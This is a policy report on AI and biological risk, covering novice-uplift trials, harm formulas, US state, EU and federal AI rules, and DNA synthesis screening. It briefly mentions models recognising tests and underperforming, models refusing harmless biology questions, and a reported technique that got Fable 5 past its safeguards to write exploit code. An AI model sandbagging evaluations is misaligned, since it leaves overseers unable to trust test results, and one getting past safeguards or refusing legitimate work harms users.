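The novices' score and the 4.16-fold gain in accuracy over the internet alone both come from Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), whose comparison covered eight sets of computer-based tasks. Scale AI, which led the work, stresses that novices with AI outperformed trained experts on several benchmarks. A critical blog post, *Novice Uplift?*, replies that accuracy rose only from about 5% to 17%. Both descriptions can be true. A fourfold gain helps someone who needs one good answer and can check it, but a person who gets five answers in six wrong will struggle to finish a long project.

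Errors accumulate in laboratory work. Suppose a novice makes five decisions in a row, and the advice on each is right 80% of the time. If the errors are unrelated and the novice catches none of them, all five decisions will be right about 33% of the time (0.8⁵). The same advice would score 80% on a benchmark that graded each decision separately.

Joe Torres, a senior author on the trial, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". An expert would catch some of these errors. Experts also write the benchmark questions, so each question already contains the right technical terms and the relevant facts. A novice looking at a failed experiment may not know which facts to mention. In the trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture for the model to examine, and people who used AI more were no better at growing cells. Both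 groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, presumably because some techniques are easier to learn by copying than by reading.

*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), a more recent benchmark, is meant to come closer to testing laboratory judgement. It uses 20 real decisions from the records of drug discovery and genomics laboratories. AI agents received everything the scientists had known at the time and were asked what to do next. Their answers were marked against 20 to 22 criteria drawn from what the laboratory decided. The two best agents, running on GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria. They interpreted past experiments well but seldom picked the right next one, although their responses to a one-sentence hint suggested that they often had the necessary knowledge.

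The company designed this test itself, with few tasks and one attempt at each. An agent could lose marks for a sensible choice that differed from the laboratory's. The effect of the hints still matters for thresholds, because a trained biologist can often supply such a hint and a novice usually can't.

The two kinds of evidence also support different conclusions. While models scored below experts, benchmarks helped companies rule out serious danger, because a model that fails written questions is unlikely to guide anyone through an experiment. Now that models score above experts, the same tests can no longer rule out serious danger, but they don't prove it either. METR proposes large trials about twice a year to check whether the quicker tests predict what people can do. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million to create the virology test, and took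 four people more than a year. The companies released four new frontier models during the trial.

### Multiplying attempts, success and harm

Even a perfect trial would measure only one part of the risk. A model could double novices' chance of success and add almost no danger if no novice ever tried, or it could help only slightly and add a great deal if thousands did. To connect ability with harm, Anterola and colleagues use a formula for each way an attacker might proceed:

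expected harm per year = attempts per year × probability of success × harm per success

They calculate this with and without AI, take the difference, and add up the differences.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose two groups a year attempt an attack, each has a 0.5% chance of success, and a successful attack kills 10,000 people. The expected harm is 100 deaths a year. If AI raises the number of attempts to three and the chance of success to 0.9%, the expected harm rises to 270 deaths a year, and AI accounts for the extra 170.

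The estimated harm depends on how a company releases its model. Anterola and colleagues multiply the harm that AI enables by an exposure factor, which they set at one for a model open to the public. If managed access cuts exposure to a tenth, the 170 extra deaths in the example fall to 17. For open weights, the factor can exceed one.

In this example, the average is 100 deaths a year, but nobody dies in about 99 years out of 100, and 10,000 people die in the remaining year. A government might reasonably spend more to prevent that catastrophe than to prevent 100 deaths every year, so it still has to make a value judgment when it uses the formula.

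An attack has several stages, so its probability of success needs a separate model. If every stage is necessary, their probabilities multiply. The next table again uses invented numbers, for four abstract stages. Each percentage is the chance of completing that stage once the attacker has completed the earlier ones.

| Case | Stage A | Stage B | Stage C | Stage D | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
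| Without AI | 50% | 20% | 10% | 50% | 0.5% |
| AI helps with stage A | 90% | 20% | 10% | 50% | 0.9% |
| AI helps with stage C | 50% | 20% | 30% | 50% | 1.5% |
| No AI, but three routes through stage C | 50% | 20% | 27% | 50% | 1.4% |

Perfect help with stage A could at most double the overall chance of success, because attackers already get through that stage half the time. Help with stage C could in principle raise it tenfold. A model might therefore answer questions about stage A very well and add little risk, while a modest improvement at stage C would be much more serious.

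The last row shows the effect of alternative routes. An attacker with three ways through stage C, each with a 10% chance of success, fails only if all three fail. The chance of getting through is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%. This assumes that the attacker can try all three and that the failures are independent. If every route needs the same missing skill, the extra routes add much less. Anterola and colleagues think two stages of a biological attack may offer such alternatives, so a harm model that allows only one route through each would underestimate the danger.

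### Why the formula gave no limit for biology

The same method did produce a proposed minimum for cyberattacks. Anterola and colleagues had an estimate of worldwide damage, about $500 billion a year (90% interval: $100 billion to $1 trillion), and a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. No model released before 2026 had completed the attack. In 2026, GPT-5.5 completed it in two of ten attempts and Claude Mythos Preview in six of ten. The proposed minimum would require stronger safeguards once a model's rate of full completion is clearly above zero. Many of the other numbers in their cyber harm model are their own assumptions, but the trigger does not depend on them.

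Biology has no comparable record because successful, sophisticated biological attacks are effectively absent from modern history. There are therefore no data for any of the three terms in the formula. Analysts may never find out that they are wrong about biological attacks, whereas incident reports will eventually contradict an overestimate of the success of cyberattacks.

There is also no biological test like the simulated network. Anterola and colleagues looked for one that models had not already mastered, that other organisations had validated, and that covered an attack from start to finish, but no existing test met all three conditions. Questions about planning have become too easy for models, and there is no agreed test for the later, physical stages.

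Anthropic's own trials of expert uplift come closest to covering the whole process, but other researchers cannot repeat them. Protocols that participants wrote with Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as those written without it. For Claude Opus 4.5 the figure was 1.97, just under the level of 2 that Anthropic had set in advance as a signal. Anthropic then judged Claude Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The samples were small and Anthropic gave no uncertainty intervals, so both the rise and the fall could be due to chance. Models have also become better at recognising tests, which could lead them to perform below their actual ability.

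Physical obstacles are still somewhat reassuring, because help with planning cannot make up for a stage that almost nobody can complete. Anterola and colleagues regard this as temporary. As laboratories automate more of their work, tasks that once needed practical skill may need only good instructions.

They could therefore only describe what a future minimum should look like. Experts would estimate how much a model helps at each stage, and a computer would combine their estimates many times to reflect their uncertainty. Stronger safeguards would apply if, at the 90th percentile of the results, the model multiplied an attacker's chance of success by more than a set factor, such as two, and if the gain came at the stages that currently stop attackers. The estimates this rule needs do not exist. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, leads a European consortium working on the problem.

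A minimum of this kind would make experts' assumptions explicit, so others could challenge them stage by stage. But it would also let a panel's opinion trigger burdensome restrictions, and nobody could check that opinion against real attacks. It would be designed for mass-casualty events with far more than the 50 deaths specified in California's law.

### How well experts forecast

The trial offered a rare chance to check expert opinion on AI and biology. Before the results came out, specialists and superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions, estimated what share of novices would complete the core tasks. Hong and colleagues report forecasts of 12% with the internet alone and 27% with AI. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. The forecasters overestimated how well novices would do without AI and expected AI to add 15 percentage points, a gain that did not appear.

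The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that participants in the same exercise also linked a future trial showing a fivefold uplift with twice the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

A fivefold uplift for novices could raise the total risk by less than five times, because novices are only one possible cause of such an outbreak. Others include trained scientists, states and perhaps laboratory accidents. If novices accounted for a quarter of the original risk, a fivefold rise in their contribution would double the total (0.75 + 5 × 0.25 = 2). This is one explanation that fits the forecasters' numbers, but they may have reasoned differently.

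A doubling is also hard to turn into policy without a baseline. If the yearly chance of such an outbreak were one in 1,000, a doubling would add one expected outbreak every 1,000 years, compared with one every 50 years if the chance were one in 50. Officials who accept the same forecast of relative risk could therefore still disagree about whether it justifies restricting a model.

The range of forecasts narrowed markedly after the forecasters saw the trial's results and one another's answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the extra information seemed to build consensus. Some of that agreement probably reflects learning, since the trial corrected a shared error. But people also tend to move towards a group's answers when they see them, so the narrower range does not necessarily mean the forecasts became more accurate.

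### Who has to prove what

Developers have generally added safeguards when they could no longer rule out danger. The alternative is to wait until someone shows that a model gives dangerous help. The Active Site trial can support either position, depending on whether one asks if it rules out dangerous help or if it demonstrates it.

The model passes on a result of "no significant difference" if those worried about it have to prove that it is dangerous. If the developer has to show that it is safe, the trial must rule out any uplift above a tolerable limit. The interval around the pooled estimate reaches 2.62, so the result would satisfy a regulator who tolerated a tripling of novices' success but not one who tolerated only a doubling.

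The rule that Anterola and colleagues sketch for a future minimum is cautious because it uses the 90th percentile rather than the most likely value. For the trial's pooled estimate, the 90th percentile would be roughly two, assuming the usual skewed distribution for an uncertain ratio. That is close to the level that might trigger stronger safeguards, even though newspapers reported that the study showed no significant uplift. The two are not strictly comparable, because the rule concerns a whole attack and the trial concerned laboratory tasks.

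One reason to act early is that safeguards take time to build. METR notes that effective filters probably took teams of engineers months, so a company that waited for a worrying trial result would have nothing ready. METR also separates the decision to start building safeguards from the decision to rely on them. Using safeguards early gives developers time to reduce wrongful refusals. Acting too late could also do more harm than acting too early, because a company can loosen an unnecessary filter within weeks but cannot reverse an epidemic.

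There is also a serious argument for waiting. No experiment can prove that a model adds zero risk, so a rule of acting whenever danger is possible would set no limit on restrictions. The most cautious models already refuse harmless biology questions, which shows the downside of such a rule. The forecasters' mistake is another reason to hesitate before restricting a tool solely because experts are worried.

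Better trials could narrow the dispute. If the pooled estimate stayed near 1.4, a trial with roughly three times as many participants could bring the upper end of the interval below two, although it might also need a wider range of tasks. Developers could share the trial's costs, which METR says are mostly fixed. They could also state beforehand which results would lead them to tighten their safeguards and which would allow looser ones, so that biologists would know what evidence could end a restriction.

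That approach suits closed models, because a developer can add protection after release if a trial turns out badly. METR limits its proposal to cases where the company can reverse the release and the risk between trials is tolerable. Developers cannot recall open weights, so they would need the evidence before release. The results of the Active Site trial came out six months after its last session. At that pace, a developer could have to hold back a model until several newer ones had overtaken it.

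## Limits set by governments on AI models: state law, EU law and a US federal order

A government can make a developer disclose its evidence about a model, or it can stop people from using the model. California and New York rely on disclosure. The European Union requires disclosure too, and since August 2026 its executive, the European Commission, can also order a model off the market. The US Congress has passed no general law on frontier models, the largest and most capable models. But in June 2026 the federal government's use of export controls took two of them out of service three days after their release.

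### California's definition of catastrophe

The law firm Goodwin calls California's SB 53 the first frontier AI safety law in the United States (*California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, a year after he vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047. It took effect on 1 January 2026.

California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Harm from a biological weapon counts only if the model provides "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing the weapon, according to the text archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

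This definition gives a number for the severity of the harm but none for its likelihood. Suppose one model has a one in 100 chance each year of contributing to an attack that kills 60 people, and another has a one in 10 million chance. Both attacks would be severe enough to count, but the law leaves the developer, and perhaps later a court, to decide whether the second risk is "material".

California's legislators chose the number of victims that defines a catastrophic risk. An early committee analysis from the California Assembly put it at more than 100 people, and a later analysis put it at more than 50. Both figures are far below the COVID-scale harm in Anthropic's upper threshold. Confirmed deaths from COVID-19 are about 140,000 times California's figure of 50. A model could therefore pose a catastrophic risk under state law well before it reached Anthropic's highest level.

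SB 53 applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a model. Smaller developers of such models need only publish basic facts, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The legislature conceded in the law's opening findings that models from smaller companies might also become dangerous, and that it might then have to legislate again.

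### What the law leaves to the developer

Each large developer defines its own capability thresholds, chooses how to test for them and decides which safeguards to apply. It must describe how it uses outside evaluators and how it incorporates national and international standards, but the law sets no minimum for either. It can also change a threshold if it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days. The law allows changes such as Anthropic's May 2026 rewrite of its threshold for novel weapons.

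The law does make a company's promises enforceable. A developer that ignores its own framework or misleads the public about it can face a civil penalty, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. The risk of a penalty gives companies some reason to write vague promises, which are harder to break. The law's reporting rules discourage vagueness, because outsiders can compare what competing companies publish.

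Under one exclusion, a developer need not count information that people can already find in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a broadly trained general model). A chatbot that repeats a textbook therefore adds no catastrophic risk under this rule. But a company can't excuse its model by showing that a rival's chatbot gives the same answer. This partly closes the loophole Koessler and colleagues identified, in which every company treats its competitors' models as part of the baseline risk.

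Developers must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. This duty is of limited use for biology because misuse counts as a critical safety incident only once a catastrophic risk has caused harm, and theft of a model's weights counts only if someone is hurt as a result. If a user got past a model's filters and obtained dangerous biological advice, but police arrested the user before anyone was harmed, the developer would probably have nothing to report under these rules.

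Large developers must also send the office confidential summaries of the risks from their internal use of frontier models, normally every three months. From January 2027 the office will publish an anonymised yearly report on incidents, and another state department will recommend changes to the law's definitions. Neither body is required to say how much biological risk is acceptable.

### New York's version and the audits in Illinois

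New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definition of catastrophic risk, including the exclusion for public information. According to *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster, the two states require identical frameworks and transparency reports.

New York is stricter about oversight. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that it occurred. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, funded by large developers, will receive the reports. Large developers cannot develop or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement that names their owners and contacts. This filing requirement is closer to registering a business than to licensing a medicine, because the developer does not have to prove that the model is safe.

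The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A first penalty would be at most 0.2% of yearly revenue for the smallest company that counts as large, so bad publicity may be a stronger deterrent.

*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* records that the state legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and that Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December and signed the negotiated amendments on 27 March 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, about a year and a half after the legislature passed it.

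Illinois's SB 315 adds audits. An earlier draft of California's SB 53 would also have required them, starting in 2030, a date the Assembly committee chose to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow. The final version of SB 53 requires developers only to describe how they use third parties.

An auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it promised, kept the results and applied the right safeguards, which is valuable when outsiders would otherwise see only an edited report. But if the law sets no level of acceptable risk, the auditor can only check the company against its own threshold. Audits would constrain developers much more if legislators or a standards body also set a minimum standard for all of them.

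### The European Union's trigger and its Code of Practice

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, which became law in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model has "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. This threshold is a tenth of California's, and no revenue test applies. The developer must notify the Commission and can argue that its model doesn't pose systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, for example because of its abilities or its number of users.

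Computing power is a useful trigger for regulation because a developer can estimate it before training starts, whereas learning what the finished model can do in biology may take months of testing. But computing power doesn't measure how dangerous a model is. If a company finds a more efficient training method, its next model could be better at biology and still fall below the threshold. A specialised biological model may use far less computing power than a chatbot and may not count as general-purpose.

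Once a model has the label, its developer must evaluate it, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. These duties also apply to models with open weights. The Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, mention chemical and biological risks and the possibility that a model could lower barriers to developing weapons.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, gives the details. Signing is voluntary. Developers that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the Act, while those that refuse must show this another way. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

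That chapter names chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm as one of four risks that every signatory must assess. The signatory has to consider whether its model significantly lowers the barriers for malicious actors or increases the harm they could do. It then defines risk levels, usually in terms of capabilities, and explains why it considers the risk at each level acceptable. It must leave a margin for uncertainty.

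So the developer still proposes how much risk is acceptable. Unlike a developer under California's law, however, a signatory commits to go ahead only if the risk is acceptable by its own criteria. It must also send the Commission's AI Office a report on the model and normally involve independent evaluators. Anthropic, by contrast, no longer promises in its own policy to pause for a model that crosses only the policy's upper biological threshold.

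Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules. It can demand documents, evaluate a model directly or through independent experts, and require the developer to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model or order its withdrawal or recall, though recall would achieve little for a model with open weights. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

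These powers let the Commission reject what a company considers acceptable risk, but the Act doesn't set a figure that the Commission must use instead. The Commission's first serious dispute over a biological threshold would therefore matter well beyond the company involved, because it would have to explain why it accepted one level of uplift and not another.

### Voluntary testing in the United States

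The main federal testing institute is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology in the Commerce Department. It has made voluntary agreements with developers to test models for national security risks, including biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. Its partners include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. CAISI has no general power to block a release, and Congress has not yet established it in law.

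In early May 2026 the Trump administration was reportedly considering a much stronger measure. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, compared it to the Food and Drug Administration's reviews, in which a company needs clearance before it can sell a drug. Trump then postponed signing an order because he worried that it could weaken America's technological lead, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026).

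The version the president signed on 2 June, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, makes participation voluntary and rules out using its testing provisions to create a mandatory licence. It gives agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities. If the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides that a model is a "covered frontier model", its developer may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

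The order does not mention biology and names nobody to decide when a model's biological abilities are too dangerous, though CAISI's agreements still allow biological tests. Even for cyberattacks, the White House denied that it was overseeing models. King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* quotes the White House as saying, "that level of government overreach would have chilling effects on free speech and innovation".

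One argument for keeping the test classified is that a detailed list of dangerous abilities could guide an attacker. Another is that a developer that knew the questions could train its model to score well or badly on them. These arguments are even stronger for biology. But a government could keep the questions secret and still publish the likelihood and scale of harm it refuses to accept, which the public does not learn under the June order.

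### Eighteen days without Fable 5

On 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order, Anthropic released its new model in two versions, Claude Fable 5 for the public and the less restricted Claude Mythos 5 for selected partners.

At 5:21 pm Washington time on 12 June, Anthropic received a government directive barring all foreign nationals from both models, including people inside the United States and the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

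The reported concern was cyber misuse, and there is no public indication that biological risk played any part. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and officials had provided only verbal evidence of a narrow way round the safeguards. The company later learned that the concern came from researchers at Amazon, who had found a method that led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to produce code showing how to exploit one of them.

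Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that this revealed no ability unique to the new model. In the company's tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could reproduce the one demonstration. Anthropic has a stake in this conclusion, but at least one outside expert took a similar view. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who said Anthropic was not paying her, described the behaviour as "the model working as intended" for defence, according to an Atlantic article quoted by Willison (2026).

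The comparison with other models is strong evidence about the demonstration itself, but weaker evidence about what else the method might have unlocked. If officials feared that a skilled attacker could extend the method to abilities found only in Mythos 5, showing that older models could match the demonstration would not address that fear. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* mentions reports that officials worried about a group linked to China, but these reports rest on anonymous sources. Without a published explanation, nobody outside the government can tell which fear led to the directive or how well the evidence supported it.

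The government relaxed its position in stages. On 26 June the Commerce Department cleared Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners" (Fortune, 2026), while the public still could not use Fable 5. The version with fewer safeguards returned first, which makes sense if the department trusted checks on users more than filters on answers. Managed access for biologists is based on the same reasoning.

On 30 June it lifted the remaining controls, and public access to Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, help develop standards for future models, and report malicious activity. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) noted that it was unclear what the company had changed to meet concerns about access by foreign nationals.

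Anthropic changed the filters by training a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The new classifier also interrupts harmless coding work more often. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, considered both extraordinarily strong.

### A decision without a published threshold

The government overrode Anthropic's judgement that the model was safe enough to sell, but had not published any threshold that the model had crossed. The classified test in the June order was not due until August, and the order covered voluntary access before release, not the recall of a commercial product.

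Anthropic warned that requiring the withdrawal of every model with a narrow weakness in its safeguards would halt almost all new releases, because no developer can yet prevent all such weaknesses. It also said that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. So the company objected to how the government made its decision as well as to the evidence.

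A defender of the directive could answer that officials had to act before the facts were settled. If the weakness had been serious, waiting for a full investigation might have given attackers weeks to use it. The government could also reverse the decision, as it later did. Yet the shutdown harmed businesses that had built the models into their software and security teams that used them for defence. Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people had access to Fable 5.

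Export controls were also a clumsy tool. The directive restricted access by nationality, so on paper it would have cut off a trusted foreign engineer in California but not a malicious American. In practice, it ended access to the model for both. National Law Review called the directive the first known use of export-control powers against a particular frontier model.

Anthropic's proposed remedy is a common scale for rating weaknesses in safeguards, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The draft scores a technique for bypassing safeguards on how much ability it unlocks beyond existing tools, how many harmful tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. Governments could use such a scale to state in advance when they would intervene. But the companies writing it are the ones that would face a shutdown, so a regulator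 would need to decide independently which score justified one.

That month, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved customers after a federal request. Axios described the result as an "ad hoc regulatory environment". A company in that environment has good reason to consult officials before every major launch, even though the law doesn't require it.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promise to monitor their models for dangers including biosecurity and chemical threats, and to have an internal team check that their controls work. They also promise to use an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and to have a committee of independent board members make sure that the company fixes any problems.

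These promises address real weaknesses. Stelling and colleagues gave most of the company frameworks they graded a zero for internal audit, and Anthropic's policy requires an outside review only in limited circumstances. A board committee that hears directly from an external evaluator would make it harder for managers to hide a bad result.

But the accord is voluntary, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it is not a new law, appoints no common auditor and specifies no single testing method. Two auditors could therefore examine equally capable models and reach opposite conclusions about biological risk, and both companies could say they had complied with the accord. The companies will meet regularly to agree on standards.

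*White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes the accord as a move towards lighter regulation after the June order and reports that Trump called it "self-policing". On 4 October he also announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. The force's report on the risks and opportunities of AI is due within 120 days, by about the start of February 2027.

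### Legitimacy, expertise, speed and appeal

| | State laws | EU Act and Code | Federal action in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of authority | Votes in state legislatures | Votes by the European Parliament and member states | Presidential order and existing export-control powers |
| Who judges the model | Mainly the developer | The developer, then the AI Office | CAISI and security agencies |
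| Time taken | Under a year in California, about 18 months from first passage in New York | More than five years from proposal to enforcement | Three days from release to withdrawal |
| How a developer can object | Defend a penalty case in court | Reply to the Commission, then go to the EU's Court of Justice | Negotiate; limited review in court |

The legislatures have the better claim to legitimacy because they debated their rules in public and voters can read them. The federal government also acts for an elected president, but nobody had debated the standard it applied to Fable 5. In each case, legitimacy is limited because the decisions also affect people who cannot vote there. California's rules affect people in Ohio and India, and the federal directive removed a model from users worldwide.

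Expertise is distributed almost the other way round. The NSA and CAISI can test models and compare the results with intelligence about possible attackers. State emergency planners and financial regulators would find that hard to do. The EU's AI Office can examine models and bring in outside specialists. For biology, any of these bodies would also need people who understand laboratory work, because a model's strong result on a written test does not show what a user could do in a laboratory.

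New York's timetable is too slow for an urgent danger, because developers will have released several generations of models between the legislature's first vote and the date the law takes effect. The three-day federal intervention had a different flaw, which was that the company did not know what evidence would end it. A statute could combine the two approaches by letting an agency suspend a model immediately but requiring it to give written reasons within days. The suspension would lapse unless a court or independent panel approved it. The agency could keep sensitive details from the public but show them to the court or panel.

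Appeals matter to people other than developers. A biologist who loses access to a useful model has no obvious way to contest a federal directive, and the June order, by its own terms, creates no rights enforceable against the government. Someone who thinks a company's threshold is too lax also has little recourse. New York's Act, for example, does not let private citizens sue over violations, so they must persuade the attorney general to act.

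### Who may regulate: the dispute over pre-emption

Federal law can override, or pre-empt, state law. The administration and much of the technology industry want a single national standard that would stop states from writing their own rules for AI developers, but Congress has not passed one so far. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill.

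Trump then signed Executive Order 14365 in December 2025. It directed the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws his administration considered onerous. The Federal Trade Commission later proposed a statement that federal rules implicitly override conflicting state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports the response of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, that neither a president nor an agency can abolish a state law without authority from Congress.

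The industry mainly argues that complying with many different rules is costly. The Computer & Communications Industry Association counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. It estimates that pre-emption would improve federal finances by about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that this estimate is based on the association's own assumptions.

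The cost argument is weaker for catastrophic risk than for AI regulation in general. Those 1,134 bills covered many subjects. California and New York define catastrophic risk identically and accept the same framework and reports, so a developer can reuse most of its work. The differences between states, such as New York's faster reporting or Illinois's audits, are modest burdens for companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The industry has a stronger argument about future laws, because another state could still adopt a conflicting definition.

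In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft bill that would have limited state powers over AI in exchange for federal duties on developers. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that it used the same figures of 50 people and $1 billion. Licensed independent auditors would have checked large developers every six months, with full access to records and staff, and penalties could have reached $1 million per violation per day. The draft would also have established CAISI in law, given it $300 million over three years, and barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models.

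The two representatives later split the draft into 11 bills. The bill on catastrophic risk, the FRONTIER Act, went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee in July. Trahan's office said it would replace the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois with federal rules (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a vote in December.

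The bargaining changed after the November elections, in which Democrats won majorities in both chambers. They will take control in January 2027. On 19 November Trahan proposed rewriting the bill to override only weaker state laws, an approach known as "floor preemption". Obernolte has not endorsed the change, and Trahan may go ahead without him, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The Leadership Now Project, a business group, has called for the government to have the power to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models, which would give decisions like the one about Fable 5 a statutory basis.

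A federal floor would protect the public in states that have no such law and leave other states free to set stricter rules. It would also disappoint companies that want a single set of rules. Some federal and state requirements would be easy to compare. If Congress required incident reports within seven days, for instance, that rule would displace California's 15-day deadline and leave New York's 72-hour deadline in force. Others would be harder, such as whether a federal audit every six months protects people better than a state office that receives confidential risk summaries every three. Trahan has not released the full text, so it is unclear who would make that judgment.

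## Screening orders for synthetic DNA: the US policy of November 2026

Congress has not passed a law on synthetic DNA either, although agreement on what it should require is much wider. Republicans and Democrats have cosponsored bills, major suppliers have endorsed legislation, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have signed a letter asking for mandatory screening. For now, the country relies on a White House policy issued on 5 November 2026 that applies only to people and institutions that receive federal funding for life sciences research.

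### How a supplier screens an order

A customer orders DNA by sending the supplier a text file in which each letter stands for a nucleotide, one of the units that make up DNA and RNA. The supplier's software compares the letters with databases of known pathogens and toxins, one stretch at a time, because a match may cover only a short section of a long order.

According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, the 2024 federal framework counted a stretch of 200 nucleotides as a sequence of concern if it matched a federally regulated pathogen or toxin more closely than anything else. The framework made an exception for stretches with an identical copy in an unregulated organism, because dangerous microbes share many ordinary genes with harmless relatives.

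Gammack, who heads a DNA supplier, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that after a match, staff investigate the customer, the institution and the intended use. A flagged order can still end in a sale, since a vaccine laboratory, for example, may have a good reason to order a gene from a regulated virus. The supplier can also delay the order while it asks questions, or refuse it.

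If the supplier can't settle its doubts, it reports the order to the authorities. It also keeps a record so that investigators can later find out who bought what. *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, from ASPR, the federal health department's preparedness office, recommends that customers also check and record anyone to whom they pass on a sequence of concern.

### What NSTM-6 requires

The November policy is formally the 2026 National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, or NSTM-6. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that also works on biological threats, describes the policy's main terms in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Anyone who receives federal life sciences funding, directly or through another grantee, must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified "Adherent Suppliers". To qualify, a supplier must screen every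 order of 50 or more nucleotides, verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.

Suppliers must use a screener (the software or service that checks the sequences) that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, and cannot just declare that their screening works. NIST will write the standards and test screeners and suppliers by trying to make them fail. Screeners will also send flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, so reports will no longer depend entirely on a supplier's willingness to turn in its own customer.

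The policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA inside the customer's laboratory, where no supplier sees the order. The 2024 framework dealt with the sale of these machines. NSTM-6 requires the machines themselves to block any job that a verified screener has not authorised, apart from limited offline use under conditions that NIST has checked. The rule applies only to new machines, a large exception that Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of an article in *Science*. The government encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange old machines but does not require it.

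A grantee who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and become ineligible for federal money for up to five years. The government can also use the False Claims Act, the federal law against defrauding the government. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution, so universities have a strong reason to control how their laboratories buy DNA. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects this to create a lot of work for biosafety officers.

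The government will phase in the requirements over 340 days, so they reach full force in October 2027.

### Twenty years of guidance and postponement

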